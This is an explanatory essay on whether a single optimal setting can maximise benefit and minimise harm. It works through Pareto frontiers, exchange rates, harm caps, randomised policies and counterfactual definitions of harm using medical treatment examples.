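# Whether a single optimal configuration exists for a system that maximises benefit while minimising harm

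## What does it mean to maximise benefit and minimise harm?

"Maximise benefit and minimise harm" is a standard instruction in research ethics, medicine and, more recently, AI governance. Anyone who follows it must choose, from all the ways a system could work, one that does as much good and as little harm as possible. The wording suggests that such an option exists and that careful enough engineering would find it. Whether it exists depends partly on mathematics and partly on what people mean by benefit and harm, and these two issues are easily confused.

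The best-known source of the wording is the *Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which sets out principles for medical and behavioural research on people in the United States. The report treats beneficence as an obligation rather than optional kindness, and gives two rules for it, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms".

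The Commission calls these rules complementary, but they can conflict. A researcher who had only the maximise-and-minimise rule might injure one patient for a large enough gain to others. In the Commission's account, the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that nobody should injure one person, however much others stand to gain. The Commission did not go so far. It pointed out that researchers must learn what is harmful before they can avoid it, and that learning this may expose people to risk. Somebody therefore has to decide when the benefits justify a risk and when to forgo them. The Commission offered a framework for such decisions but conceded that its principles would not always settle a particular case beyond dispute.

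Later documents on technology use the same pair of verbs. The *Menlo Report*, a guide to the ethics of research on information and communication technology, repeats Belmont's principles and adds a fourth about law and the public interest. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI, writes in *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* that policymakers who follow its principles can guide the technology "to maximize its benefits and minimize its risks". NIST, the US standards institute, similarly refers to minimising negative impacts and maximising positive ones in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary risk framework.

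OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" as a general principle, qualified by what is safe and feasible, and "Minimizing harm" as the next. These principles conflict when a user asks for help in hurting someone, and OpenAI concedes that goals this broad cannot dictate what the model should do. It therefore ranks instructions by authority, with rules at the top that no user or developer can override. It also lists "red-line principles", for example that nobody should ever use its models to help create biological weapons.

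So OpenAI, like the Commission, uses both flat prohibitions and optimising language. A prohibition rules out some ways of running a system, however much good they might do. The maximise-and-minimise rule is supposed to govern the choice among the rest.

### An example and its terms

Suppose a health service uses an automated system to decide which of 1,000 people to treat. Of these people, 100 need the treatment, but nobody can tell for certain in advance which ones. The system estimates each person's probability of needing it and treats everyone whose estimate is above some threshold.

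A configuration, or setting, fully specifies how such a system decides. Here the setting is the threshold, once the method of estimating is fixed. In another system it might be a set of weights or a written rule. Computer scientists usually call it a policy, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) define in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* as a mapping from each state the system may encounter to the probability of taking each available action. "Treat everyone" and "treat no one" are crude settings in this sense.

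An objective is a quantity that the designer wants as large or as small as possible. The example has two objectives. Benefit, *B*, is the number of needed treatments the system gives, from 0 to 100. Harm, *H*, is the number of unnecessary treatments it gives, from 0 to 900. When a person needs treatment and does not get it, *B* falls and *H* stays the same. Some would say that this person is harmed too, and philosophers dispute how to distinguish harm from a failure to benefit, but including the missed treatment in both *B* and *H* would count the same loss twice.

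A benefit is something good for somebody, and a harm is something bad for somebody. In the full text on the website of HHS, the US health department, the Commission defines a benefit as something of positive value related to health or welfare, and a risk as a possibility that harm may occur. People who speak of "high risk" often leave it unclear whether they mean a likely harm or a severe one. On the Commission's usage, benefits should be compared with harms, and risks with chances of benefit. The OECD's phrase instead compares benefits with risks. That is harmless in a slogan, but a calculation done that way would treat benefits as certain and discount only the harms. *B* and *H* both count outcomes, so a designer who must choose before the outcomes are known can treat them alike by using the expected number of each.

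The example still lacks a way to weigh one count against the other. This requires an exchange rate, *w*, which is how much benefit one unit of harm cancels. In the example, *w* is the badness of one unnecessary treatment divided by the goodness of one needed treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) make the comparison with currency in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, an introduction to a method for judging medical tests. They imagine a merchant who buys wine in France for €1 million and sells it in America for $1.5 million. Calculating his profit requires converting the euros into dollars; at $1.25 to the euro, it is $250,000. Needed treatments correspond to the merchant's income and unnecessary ones to his expenditure, and they too must be converted into a common unit before one can be subtracted from the other.

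The rate can be based on the trade-offs a doctor would accept. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would carry out no more than ten biopsies (the removal of a tissue sample) to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for one useful one, so *w* is 1/9. (Vickers and colleagues use "exchange rate" for the reciprocal, nine, which is the number of unnecessary interventions that one needed intervention is worth.) Once *w* is set, the two objectives can be combined into a single score, *B* − *wH*, measured in units of needed treatments.

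The Commission would probably have been wary of such a formula. It remarked that describing benefits and risks as "balanced" or in a "favorable ratio" is metaphorical, and it thought quantitative techniques would rarely be available for judging research. It wanted the analysis to be as systematic and non-arbitrary as possible. An exchange rate between benefit and harm makes the metaphor exact, but it requires somebody to choose a number.

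### Four claims in one phrase

A person who asserts that an optimal configuration exists may mean any of these:

- Some setting is not dominated.
- Given an agreed exchange rate, some setting is best.
- Only one setting is best at that rate.
- One setting is best for everyone.

They differ a good deal in strength, and evidence for one may not support another. A hypothetical diagnostic test from Vickers and colleagues illustrates the differences. It detects 40% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Among the 1,000 people in the example, treating only those who test positive would give 40 needed treatments and 90 unnecessary ones, while treating everyone would give 100 needed and 900 unnecessary.

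One setting dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose a cheaper test also leads to 40 needed treatments but to 120 unnecessary ones. The original test dominates it, and nobody who wants more benefit and less harm has a reason, on these two counts, to prefer the cheaper one, however they weigh benefit against harm. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives the general form: a dominated option can never have higher utility than the option that dominates it, as long as utility rises whenever any objective improves. The claim that an undominated setting exists is therefore modest. It means only that no other available setting does better than that one on some objective without doing worse on another, and there may be many such settings. For example, neither the original test nor treating everyone dominates the other,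 since treating everyone reaches 60 more people who need treatment and 810 more who do not.

*Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, divides Belmont's rule into two tasks in its section on *Beneficence*. The first, which is largely technical, is to improve the study, for instance by screening out people whom it would be likely to hurt or by offering counselling to participants. The second is to judge whether the remaining risks and benefits are acceptably balanced, an ethical question on which outsiders may have more insight than specialists. Removing dominated settings belongs to the first task. It cannot settle the second, because among the settings that remain, any gain in one objective requires a loss in the other.

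Comparing the two options further requires the exchange rate. At the doctor's rate of 1/9, the test scores 40 − 90/9 = 30 and treating everyone scores 100 − 900/9 = 0, so the test is better by the equivalent of 30 needed treatments with no unnecessary ones. Hayes and colleagues explain more generally that, with several objectives and no information about priorities, settings have only a partial ordering: in some pairs one setting is better, but other pairs can't be ranked. A function that combines the objectives into one number gives a complete ordering, in which any two settings can be compared. The claim that some setting is best given an agreed rate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has agreed on a rate, or that the agreed rate is a good one.

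Several settings can also tie for best, so proving that a best setting exists does not prove that there is only one. Hayes and colleagues observe that a problem with a single objective has one optimal value but may have several policies that attain it. Some ties make no practical difference. If nobody's estimated probability falls between 10% and 11%, for example, thresholds at those two figures treat exactly the same people. But very different policies can also tie. Suppose that no test were available and the health service could only treat everyone or treat no one. At a rate of 1/9, both rules score 0, though one treats a thousand people and the other treats none. A designer would still have to choose between them, and the score would not help.

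The claim that one setting is best for everyone is different in kind. It requires the same setting to be best for each person the system affects, by that person's own judgement of what is good and bad and by how much. A proof at one fixed value of *w* cannot establish this, because the claim covers every value of *w* that people actually hold. Yet many readers probably take "the optimal configuration" to mean best for everyone. A designer who proves that a setting is best at a rate of 1/9 and then calls the system optimal can therefore be understood as having proved that it is best for everyone affected.

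### The objection from perspective

In its simple form, the main objection to optimal configurations is that what counts as a benefit, and how much it counts, depends on perspective and personal preference. It concludes that there is no fact about which setting does the most good and the least harm, and therefore no optimal setting.

*The common good*, part of MOOC.fi's online course on the ethics of AI, sets out a simple method for deciding what to do: list the possible actions, estimate the benefits and harms of each, and choose the one with the greatest benefit after subtracting the harms. It then objects that risks and benefits are hard to compare, partly because they depend on circumstances, culture, value commitments and "subjective and diverse preferences". A faster car may be better for racing but wrong for a school run. The course's main case is a city that uses machine learning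 to predict which citizens will fall ill, so that doctors can invite them in early. Many people would want to know that they are at high risk, but some would rather not know and would find the letter intrusive.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that the meaning of "helpful" and "safe" depends heavily on context and value-laden decisions, and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. OpenAI is responding to the suggestion that a sufficiently capable model could work out the right behavior from a short goal such as being helpful and safe.

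The premise matters in the treatment example because the better rule depends on how a patient weighs unnecessary treatments against needed ones. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants above all to catch a lethal cancer in time, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. If the second patient shares the doctor's rate of 1/9, the test beats treating everyone by 30 to 0. If the first would accept twenty unnecessary treatments for one needed treatment, a rate of 1/20, treating everyone scores 100 − 900/20, or 55, and beats the test, which scores 40 − 90/20, or 35.5. The patients agree about every fact, including how many people each rule would treat and how many of those would need it, and neither has miscalculated.

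This argument counts against the claim that one setting is best for everyone. It doesn't count against the claim about an agreed rate, which concerns only what follows once people have settled on one. An objector may answer that people never do settle on a rate, so the second claim has no use, but it could still be true. Disagreement over the rate also has no bearing on whether the best setting at a given rate is unique, which depends on whether settings tie. Nor is the two patients' disagreement a reason to use the cheaper test with its 120 unnecessary treatments, since that test is worse at both 1/9 and 1/20.

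That last point assumes that people agree on which outcomes are benefits and which are harms. Both patients count needed treatments as a benefit and unnecessary ones as a harm, and disagree only about how much weight to give each. The citizen who would rather not know disagrees about whether an early warning is a benefit at all. If people differ in that way, a setting that is dominated on one person's list of benefits and harms may not be dominated on another's. The word "preference" in the objection covers both kinds of disagreement, but they cast doubt on different claims.

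## Can two goals be optimised at the same time?

The instruction also faces a mathematical objection that does not depend on anyone's preferences. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made it in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an essay on population growth and shared resources. Hardin argued that Jeremy Bentham's goal of "the greatest good for the greatest number" was impossible to reach, for two reasons. The biological reason was that the world supplies a finite amount of energy, so the largest possible population would have almost none left for anything but staying alive. The mathematical reason was that it is "not mathematically possible to maximize for two (or more) variables at the same ...". Minimising harm is the same as maximising its negative, so if Hardin was right, no system could maximise benefit and minimise harm at the same time.

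Hardin cited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* founded game theory. Their passage is more careful than his summary of it. They too were discussing the greatest-good slogan, and they called a principle of maximising two functions at once self-contradictory if taken literally, but their reason was that "in general" one function has no maximum where the other has one. They compared the slogan to telling a firm to obtain the most revenue for the least outlay. They thought anyone who means a weighted average of the two aims, or an order of importance between them, should say so.

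Hardin's version lacks the exceptions that "in general" allows. As a universal claim it is false, because two functions can reach their best values at the same point. Suppose the health service could choose only between the two tests in the previous section that each lead to 40 needed treatments, one with 90 unnecessary treatments and the other with 120. The test with 90 is best on both counts, since it gives the same benefit as the other and does less harm.

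Most difficult choices still have no option that is best on both goals. *Vector Programming*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a buyer who wants the cheapest bicycle and also the lightest. Probably no bicycle is both, and if one were, the choice would be easy. In the treatment example, the goals are likely to conflict because lowering the threshold adds people to the treated group and removes nobody, so the numbers of needed and unnecessary treatments can each only rise or stay the same. If the designer can choose any threshold, one of them is best on both counts only when everyone who needs treatment has a higher estimate than everyone who doesn't.

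Hardin thought choice was possible despite this difficulty. Later in the same essay, he wrote that people do compare unlike goods in real life, and that this takes only "a criterion of judgment and a system of weighting". He and the two game theorists agree on that point.

### Five settings

Suppose the health service can choose from five settings for its 1,000 people. Settings A to D are thresholds on one method of estimating who needs treatment, ordered from strictest to most lenient, and E is a threshold on an older method. The score is again the number of needed treatments minus *w* times the number of unnecessary ones.

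| Setting | Needed | Unnecessary | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 0.3 | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.02 | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 37 | 39 | 39.8 | above 0.6 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 10 | 52 | 64 | 68.8 | 0.167 to 0.6 |
| C | 85 | 150 | −65 | 40 | 70 | 82 | 0.05 to 0.167 |
| D | 95 | 350 | −255 | −10 | 60 | 88 | below 0.05 |
| E | 80 | 200 | −120 | 20 | 60 | 76 | never |

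No setting is best on both counts, since D has the most benefit and A the least harm. A setting with 95 needed treatments and only 10 unnecessary ones would be, but none of the five comes near it. (Specialists call such a combination of best values the ideal point.)

C dominates E because it gives five more needed treatments and fifty fewer unnecessary ones. Each step from A to D increases both counts, so none of these four settings dominates another. They make up the Pareto frontier, the set of available settings that no other available setting dominates. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had described the idea earlier (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*).

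To choose an option on the frontier, the service has to compare neighbouring ones. Moving from A to B adds 30 needed treatments and 50 unnecessary ones. This raises the score if 50*w* is less than 30, so *w* must be below 0.6. Moving from B to C adds 15 needed and 90 unnecessary treatments, which raises the score if *w* is below 15/90, or about 0.167. Moving from C to D adds 10 needed and 200 unnecessary treatments, which raises the score if *w* is below 0.05. Each step adds people who are less likely to need the treatment, so each requires a lower *w* than the one before.

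The doctor with a rate of 1/9 would choose C. For the patient with school-age children, whose rate is 1/20, or 0.05, C and D both score 77.5, although C treats 235 people and D treats 445.

A setting can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice. At a rate of 0.1, the dominated setting E scores the same as D and far higher than A. A service that moved from E to A would be adopting a Pareto-optimal system but making things much worse by its own standards. Dominance establishes only that C is better than E.

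Any setting with the highest weighted score is always on the frontier, provided that both objectives have positive weight. Grasmair (2024) proves this in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer* by showing that if another setting dominated it, that setting would have a higher weighted score. Both weights must be positive because at *w* = 0, for example, harm drops out of the score. The tests with 90 and 120 unnecessary treatments then tie at 40, and a designer who looked only at the score might pick the dominated one.

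A designer can set the exchange rate at different stages. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish methods in which the decision maker states preferences before the calculation, after it, or in several rounds during it. If the rate is set beforehand, the computer only has to return one setting. Otherwise it has to return the frontier, or a sample of it, and the decision maker chooses after seeing how much harm comes with each gain in benefit. In the table, someone unsure whether *w* is 0.07 or 0.15 would see from the frontier that C is best at both values.

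### When a best setting exists, and when there is only one

With finitely many settings and a fixed *w*, a best setting always exists, since a finite list of scores has a highest value. This covers any system that runs on a digital computer, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many settings. But the best setting may be impractical to find. A large neural network has too many possible settings to score them all, so engineers test some of them and may stop at one that is better than the others they tried but not the best overall.

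Engineers usually let a threshold or a weight vary continuously, and with infinitely many settings a best one may not exist. The extreme value theorem guarantees a best setting if the score is continuous and the set of possible settings is compact. A score is continuous if it has no jumps, so that a small enough change in the setting changes the score as little as one likes. When each setting is a finite list of numbers, the set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity.

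Drug doses show what happens without these conditions. Suppose that benefit rises steadily with the dose, there are no side effects, and the rules permit any dose below 10 mg but not 10 mg itself. Then no permitted dose is best, because the set excludes its upper boundary and there is always a slightly higher permitted dose that is better. Even the weaker claim that some setting is undominated fails, since that higher dose dominates the lower one. If the rules permit 10 mg but a toxic reaction sets in at exactly that dose, the set is compact but the score drops abruptly there, so again no dose is best. There is also no maximum if the dose has no upper limit and the score rises without bound. The first two failures hardly matter in practice, because a doctor who prescribes 9.99 mg gives up almost nothing. The third usually means that the designer has left some drawback out of the score.

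Uniqueness follows from a different condition. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as the range of doses from 0 to 10 mg does. A score is strictly concave if, between any two settings, its graph lies above the straight line joining their scores, so the graph is a dome with no straight stretches. A strictly concave score on a convex set has at most one maximum. If two settings tied for the highest score, the setting halfway between them would also be in the set and would score higher than both, which is a contradiction. Grasmair uses the same argument, with the inequalities reversed, for costs to be minimised.

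Suppose the dose *d* runs from 0 to 10 mg, the benefit is 20*d* − *d*², and the harm is *d*². Each extra milligram then adds less benefit and more harm than the one before. The score is 20*d* − (1 + *w*)*d*², which is continuous and strictly concave, so each rate *w* has exactly one best dose, *d* = 10/(1 + *w*). At *w* = 1 the best dose is 5 mg, with a benefit of 75 and a harm of 25. At *w* = 1/4 it rises to 8 mg, with a benefit of 96 and a harm of 64.

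If benefit and harm instead rise in straight lines, say 10*d* and 20*d*, then at *w* = 1/2 every dose scores zero and every dose is optimal. At any other rate the best dose is at one end of the range. When the score is a weighted sum, ties typically occur at isolated exchange rates like this. The five settings in the table have a single winner at every rate except 0.6, 1/6 and 0.05. A rate drawn at random would almost never be one of those three, but people tend to give round answers such as "one in twenty", which is how the patient with school-age children arrived at a tie.

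### Setting a limit on harm

Many people would rather set a limit on harm than decide how much benefit would justify each unit of it. They can then ask for the most benefit available within that limit. Researchers who plan radiotherapy, where a dose that destroys a tumour can also damage healthy tissue, use both approaches. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* describes how a planner can give each objective a weight and optimise the weighted sum, or optimise one objective and put bounds on all the others.

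In the table, a cap of 100 unnecessary treatments leads to B and a cap of 150 leads to C, while no setting satisfies a cap of 5. If two settings tie on benefit under the cap, the designer should take the one with less harm, or the result may be dominated. With that precaution, a designer can reach any setting on the frontier by placing the cap at that setting's own level of harm. Grasmair notes that a setting is undominated exactly when, for each objective, it is the best of the settings that do no worse than it on the others.

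Setting a cap on harm usually implies a limited range for *w*, the amount of benefit that a unit of harm cancels. A service that caps unnecessary treatments at 100 ends up with B. Choosing B over C, which would have given 15 more needed treatments but 90 more unnecessary ones, makes sense only if *w* is at least 1/6. Choosing B over A makes sense only if *w* is at most 0.6, so the service acts as if *w* were between those figures.

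The managers might reply that they had no rate in mind and chose 100 because their follow-up clinic can handle only that many patients. That would be a good reason for the cap, and the rate implied by their choice would not then reflect their values. But 15 people who need the treatment still go without it. If the managers' own rate were 1/20, they would have reason to ask what it would cost to enlarge the clinic.

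When settings vary continuously, the implied exchange rate can be a single number. In the dose example, capping harm at 25 gives a dose of 5 mg, which is also the best dose at *w* = 1. Raising the cap to 26 would allow about one more unit of benefit. Economists call this gain per extra unit of permitted harm the shadow price of the cap. It equals the exchange rate at which the same dose would maximise the weighted score.

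The two methods give different doses when the options change. Suppose an improved drug has twice the benefit of the old one at every dose and the same harm. A doctor who keeps the cap at 25 still prescribes 5 mg, but now gives up about two units of benefit to avoid the next unit of harm, so the implied rate has doubled. A doctor who keeps *w* at 1 raises the dose to about 6.7 mg, and harm rises to about 44. Both calculations are correct, but the doctors disagree about whether a better drug justifies more side effects. Nobody would notice this disagreement with only the old drug available, because both methods gave 5 mg.

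### What a weighted sum misses

Each step along the frontier in the table adds less benefit per unit of added harm than the last. If a frontier lacks this property, a weighted sum may never select some of its undominated settings, whatever the exchange rate between benefit and harm.

A clinic for another condition has 200 patients, half of whom need the treatment. Treating no one gives a benefit and harm of (0, 0). Following an old written rule gives 40 needed and 60 unnecessary treatments, or (40, 60). Treating everyone gives (100, 100). The written rule is undominated, since it does more good than treating no one and less harm than treating everyone. Its score is 40 − 60*w*, which is above the 0 for treating no one only if *w* is below 2/3, and above the 100 − 100*w* for treating everyone only if *w* is above 1.5. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so the rule never has the highest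 score. It comes closest at *w* = 1, where it scores −20 and the other two options score 0.

A cap of 60 on harm would lead to the written rule, a choice that no exchange rate between benefit and harm would produce. So a limit does not imply an exchange rate here, although it did for the five settings and for the dose.

Minimising a weighted sum of two costs can miss nearly all of the frontier. Grasmair gives an example with two dials, *x* and *y*, each running from 0 to 1, and two costs to be minimised, *x* + *y* and 2 − *x*² − *y*². Every setting with at least one dial at an end of its range is undominated, so the frontier is the whole edge of a square. But with positive weights, the weighted sum is only ever smallest at corners of the square. All four corners tie when the weights are equal, and when they are unequal the minimum is at either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

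Programmers who train AI systems by reward face the same difficulty. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that allocate resources under varying preferences, most methods still use weighted sums because they are simple, even though weighted sums approximate frontiers of this shape poorly. *GraphAllocBench* also tested other ways of combining several objectives into one number, and a smoothed version of the Chebyshev method performed best on these frontiers.

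The unsmoothed method measures how far each option falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the option whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. In the clinic example, the best values are a benefit of 100 and a harm of 0. With equal weights, treating no one falls short by 100 on benefit, treating everyone falls short by 100 on harm, and the written rule falls short by 60 on each, so the method selects the written rule. Grasmair notes that for any point on the frontier, some choice of weights will select it, whatever the frontier's shape. But the method requires a reference point, which is usually unknown for a system still in training, so *GraphAllocBench* had to keep updating an estimate of it.

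A designer who scores options by *B* − *wH* assumes that each extra unit of harm always cancels the same amount of benefit. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that such linear scores, though intuitive, cannot always express what a user prefers. Someone whose priority is to avoid an extreme in either benefit or harm might well choose the written rule from the three options.

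### Tossing a coin

The clinic has a fourth option. It could toss a fair coin for each of its 200 patients and treat those who get heads. On average this gives 50 needed treatments and 50 unnecessary ones, which is ten better than the written rule on both counts, so the coin dominates the rule. The rule does worse than chance because only 40% of the patients it selects need the treatment, compared with half of all the clinic's patients. The weighted sum didn't select the rule at any exchange rate, so it was a better guide than the list of undominated options, which included the rule.

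*A fungibility theorem*, a post by Nisan on the forum LessWrong, states a theorem that favours linear weighting for a person with several values, each of which can be measured by a number. Its main condition is convexity, which means that for any two policies and any probability *p*, there must be a third policy that yields, on every value, *p* times the result of the first plus 1 − *p* times the result of the second. Under this condition, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights. Random choice satisfies the condition when the results are expected values, because choosing one policy with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p* is itself a policy.

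The proof is easier to follow on a graph where each point is an achievable combination of benefit and harm. Convexity means that the points form a solid region without dents. For any undominated point on the region's edge, the combinations that would be better on both counts form a second convex area. None of them is achievable, so the two areas do not overlap. A straight line can always separate two convex areas that do not overlap, and here it runs through the undominated point. Its slope gives the exchange rate between benefit and harm at which no achievable combination scores higher than that point. The clinic's original three options left a dent, which randomising fills in. The written rule sat in that dent, so any straight line through it had at least one of the other two options on the better side.

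The same method works in machine learning. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies networks trained to do several tasks at once, and shows that weighted sums can fail to reach parts of the networks' frontier. Its remedy is to use one trained network with probability *t* and another with probability 1 − *t*. The expected errors are then weighted averages of the two networks' errors, so the frontier becomes convex and each point on it can be reached by some weighted sum.

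For systems that make a long series of decisions and are judged by their average cost over time, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable combinations form a solid with flat faces and corners. Any weighted sum of the goals has an optimum at a corner, and every other point on the frontier is a mixture of corners. To reach a point on the edge between two neighbouring frontier corners, the system needs to randomise in only one of the situations it may face.

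Allowing mixtures also narrows the range of exchange rates that a cap implies. With a limit of 100 unnecessary treatments, the health service in the table had to choose B, which is optimal at any exchange rate from 1/6 to 0.6. If it may randomise, it can use C with probability 4/9 and B otherwise, which gives an expected 100 unnecessary treatments and about 76.7 needed ones. That point lies on the straight line between B and C, so it is optimal only at an exchange rate of 1/6.

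At that rate, however, B, C and every mixture of them have the same score. The theorem guarantees that an undominated policy maximises some weighted sum, but other policies may maximise the same sum. A designer who wants this particular mixture can't guarantee it by setting *w* = 1/6, because the computer might return B or C, but can select it by using the cap.

### What the theorem assumes

The coin helps only if expected numbers are what matter. This assumption makes little difference if the clinic tosses separately for each patient, because each count has a standard deviation of five and the actual numbers would seldom be far from the average. If the clinic tossed once for all 200 patients, the expected result would still be (50, 50), but the actual result would be (0, 0) or (100, 100). A clinic that could cope with side effects in 60 patients but would collapse with 100 would have good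 reason to prefer the written rule to a single toss, even though the toss dominates the rule in expected numbers.

A commenter on Nisan's post illustrated this point with food and water. A person can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each, and survives for roughly as many days as the smaller supply allows. Tossing a coin to choose between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water gives an expected 500 units of each, but the person dies in about a day whichever way the coin lands. With 100 units of each, they would live for about a hundred days.

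Defenders of the theorem answered that this person has listed the wrong values. Food and water matter to them as means to survival, so the objective should have been days survived, and the coin toss is clearly worse on that objective. The reply is correct, but it limits the theorem to values that a person would want to raise on average whatever happened to the others. One participant in the discussion doubted that the things people ordinarily list as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's, meet this test. Needed and unnecessary treatments given to different people fit the theorem better than food and water do, because one patient's pointless biopsy does not make another's recovery less valuable. They fit less well if the harms are concentrated in one place, as in the clinic that collapses.

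The theorem also needs a source of chance that nobody cares about, as Nisan accepted. Another commenter raised the example of a parent with one sweet left and two children, who may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child because the toss is fairer. No weighted sum of the children's shares can express that preference, because the toss only averages the two outcomes. Patients might well care about the toss too, since some would regard a lottery for treatment as the fairest method and others would regard it as an abdication by their doctors. In either case the toss adds a benefit or a harm that (50, 50) leaves out.

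Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected to drawing advice from the theorem. He argued that a decision method can always choose undominated options without matching any single set of weights, because its choices from different menus may match different weights. For example, the doctor with a fixed cap of 25 chooses an undominated dose of both drugs, but *w* is 1 for the old drug and 2 for the improved one. Nisan replied that a person who can foresee how likely each menu is, and can commit in advance, faces only one large choice among policies for all the menus, and one set of weights suffices for that choice. In the doctor's case, this means that a single rate applied to both drugs would do at least as well on average as keeping the cap, on both benefit and harm. Dai answered that the weights then depend on the person's beliefs about what they will face, so they do not reflect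 values alone.

He also asked what the weights are for. The health service may have to choose its preferred point on the frontier before it can know that 1/6 is the right rate, in which case the weight did not help it choose. Nisan conceded that the theorem does not supply the weights. It shows that some *w* can describe a consistent chooser who meets its conditions, and this holds whether a service uses 0.02 or 0.6.

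## Are benefit and harm two quantities or one?

A designer needs an exchange rate between benefit and harm only if they are separate quantities. If a harm is just a negative benefit, the only objective is net benefit, and "minimise harm" adds nothing to "maximise benefit".

Suppose 100 patients have a disease. Without treatment, 50 would recover and 50 would die. Treatment X saves 20 of the 50 who would have died and kills nobody. Treatment Y saves 30 of those 50 but kills 10 patients who would have recovered. Either way, 70 patients survive. Anyone who counts only survivors must be indifferent between X and Y, yet many people would prefer X.

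Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a similar pair of treatments to argue that a decision system should track harm separately. They start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. To make this calculable, Richens and colleagues replace "not performed it" with a stated default action. If *U* is how well off a person is, then for that person

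harm = max(0, *U* under the default − *U* under the action)

benefit = max(0, *U* under the action − *U* under the default)

Nobody can observe both values of *U* for the same person, so the full definition averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Expected harm and expected benefit, calculated before the action, also average over its possible outcomes. Because neither quantity can fall below zero, one patient's gain does not cancel another's loss. With no treatment as the default, X has a benefit of 20 lives and a harm of 0, while Y has a benefit of 30 and a harm of 10.

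Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected well-being over the default, which is 20 lives for both treatments. A system that maximises expected well-being will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make a system more reluctant to cause harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and maximise *U* − *λh*, where *h* is the harm and *λ* is the system's harm aversion. X then scores 70 and Y scores 70 − 10*λ*, so they tie at *λ* = 0 and X scores higher for any positive *λ*. If Y saved 35 patients instead of 30, it would score 75 − 10*λ* and would beat X only for *λ* below 0.5.

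In this scalarisation, a unit of harm cancels 1 + *λ* units of benefit. The earlier rate *w* could combine two judgements: how bad an unnecessary treatment is for a patient compared with how good a needed one is, and whether harms deserve extra weight because they are harms. With X and Y, benefit and harm are both measured in lives, so only the second judgement remains.

A clinical trial could not distinguish X from Y, because under either one 70 of every hundred treated patients would survive, compared with 50 of every hundred untreated ones. Anyone the treatment kills must be among both the 50 who would have recovered without it and the 30 who die with it, so it could kill anywhere from 0 to 30 patients per hundred. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model, which specifies how each patient would respond to each option. Without one, a cautious designer could assume that each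 treatment kills 30. Both treatments would then score 70 − 30*λ*, so they would tie again, and if *λ* is above 2/3 the designer would treat nobody.

Penalising risk would avoid the need for such a model, but it can lead to odd choices. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by anything from zero to twenty, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the trade leaves the market's swings in place. It rescales or cancels the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so it does not count those swings against the trade. It makes the trade if *λ* is above about 12,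 and at lower values it multiplies the investment by twenty.

### Harm compared with what?

Y kills 10 patients who would have recovered without treatment, but Richens and colleagues allow defaults other than no treatment, such as a placebo or standard clinical policy. Suppose Y is the hospital's standard treatment, and the designer measures harm against that. Y now harms nobody, because each patient fares as they would have under the default. X harms at least 10, since Y saves 30 of the patients who would have died untreated and X saves only 20. Y therefore scores higher for any positive *λ*. The drugs and the patients are the same as before, but whichever treatment is standard has zero harm, and a rival that saves as many lives can at best tie with it.

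The default also determines whether someone has harmed another person or merely failed to benefit them. In a standard example, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on a literal reading of the comparative account she has harmed him. That seems wrong. If the default is that Alice keeps the clubs, the harm is zero. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by withholding them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make a similar point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

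In each case, people choose the default partly by asking what one person owes another or can expect from them. The definition depends on that judgement and can't supply it. This is also true of the health service. Counting its missed treatments as a reduction in *B*, with *H* unchanged, is reasonable if the default is no treatment. But a patient whose doctor had a duty to treat them could reasonably call the omission a harm.

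Some systems have a more natural default. For a program that advises experts, it is the expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a harm when an expert gets a case wrong with the program's help but would have got it right alone. A mistake the expert would have made anyway does not count as a harm, even if a better program would have prevented it. The designer sets a limit on expected harm and looks for all the settings that stay below it.

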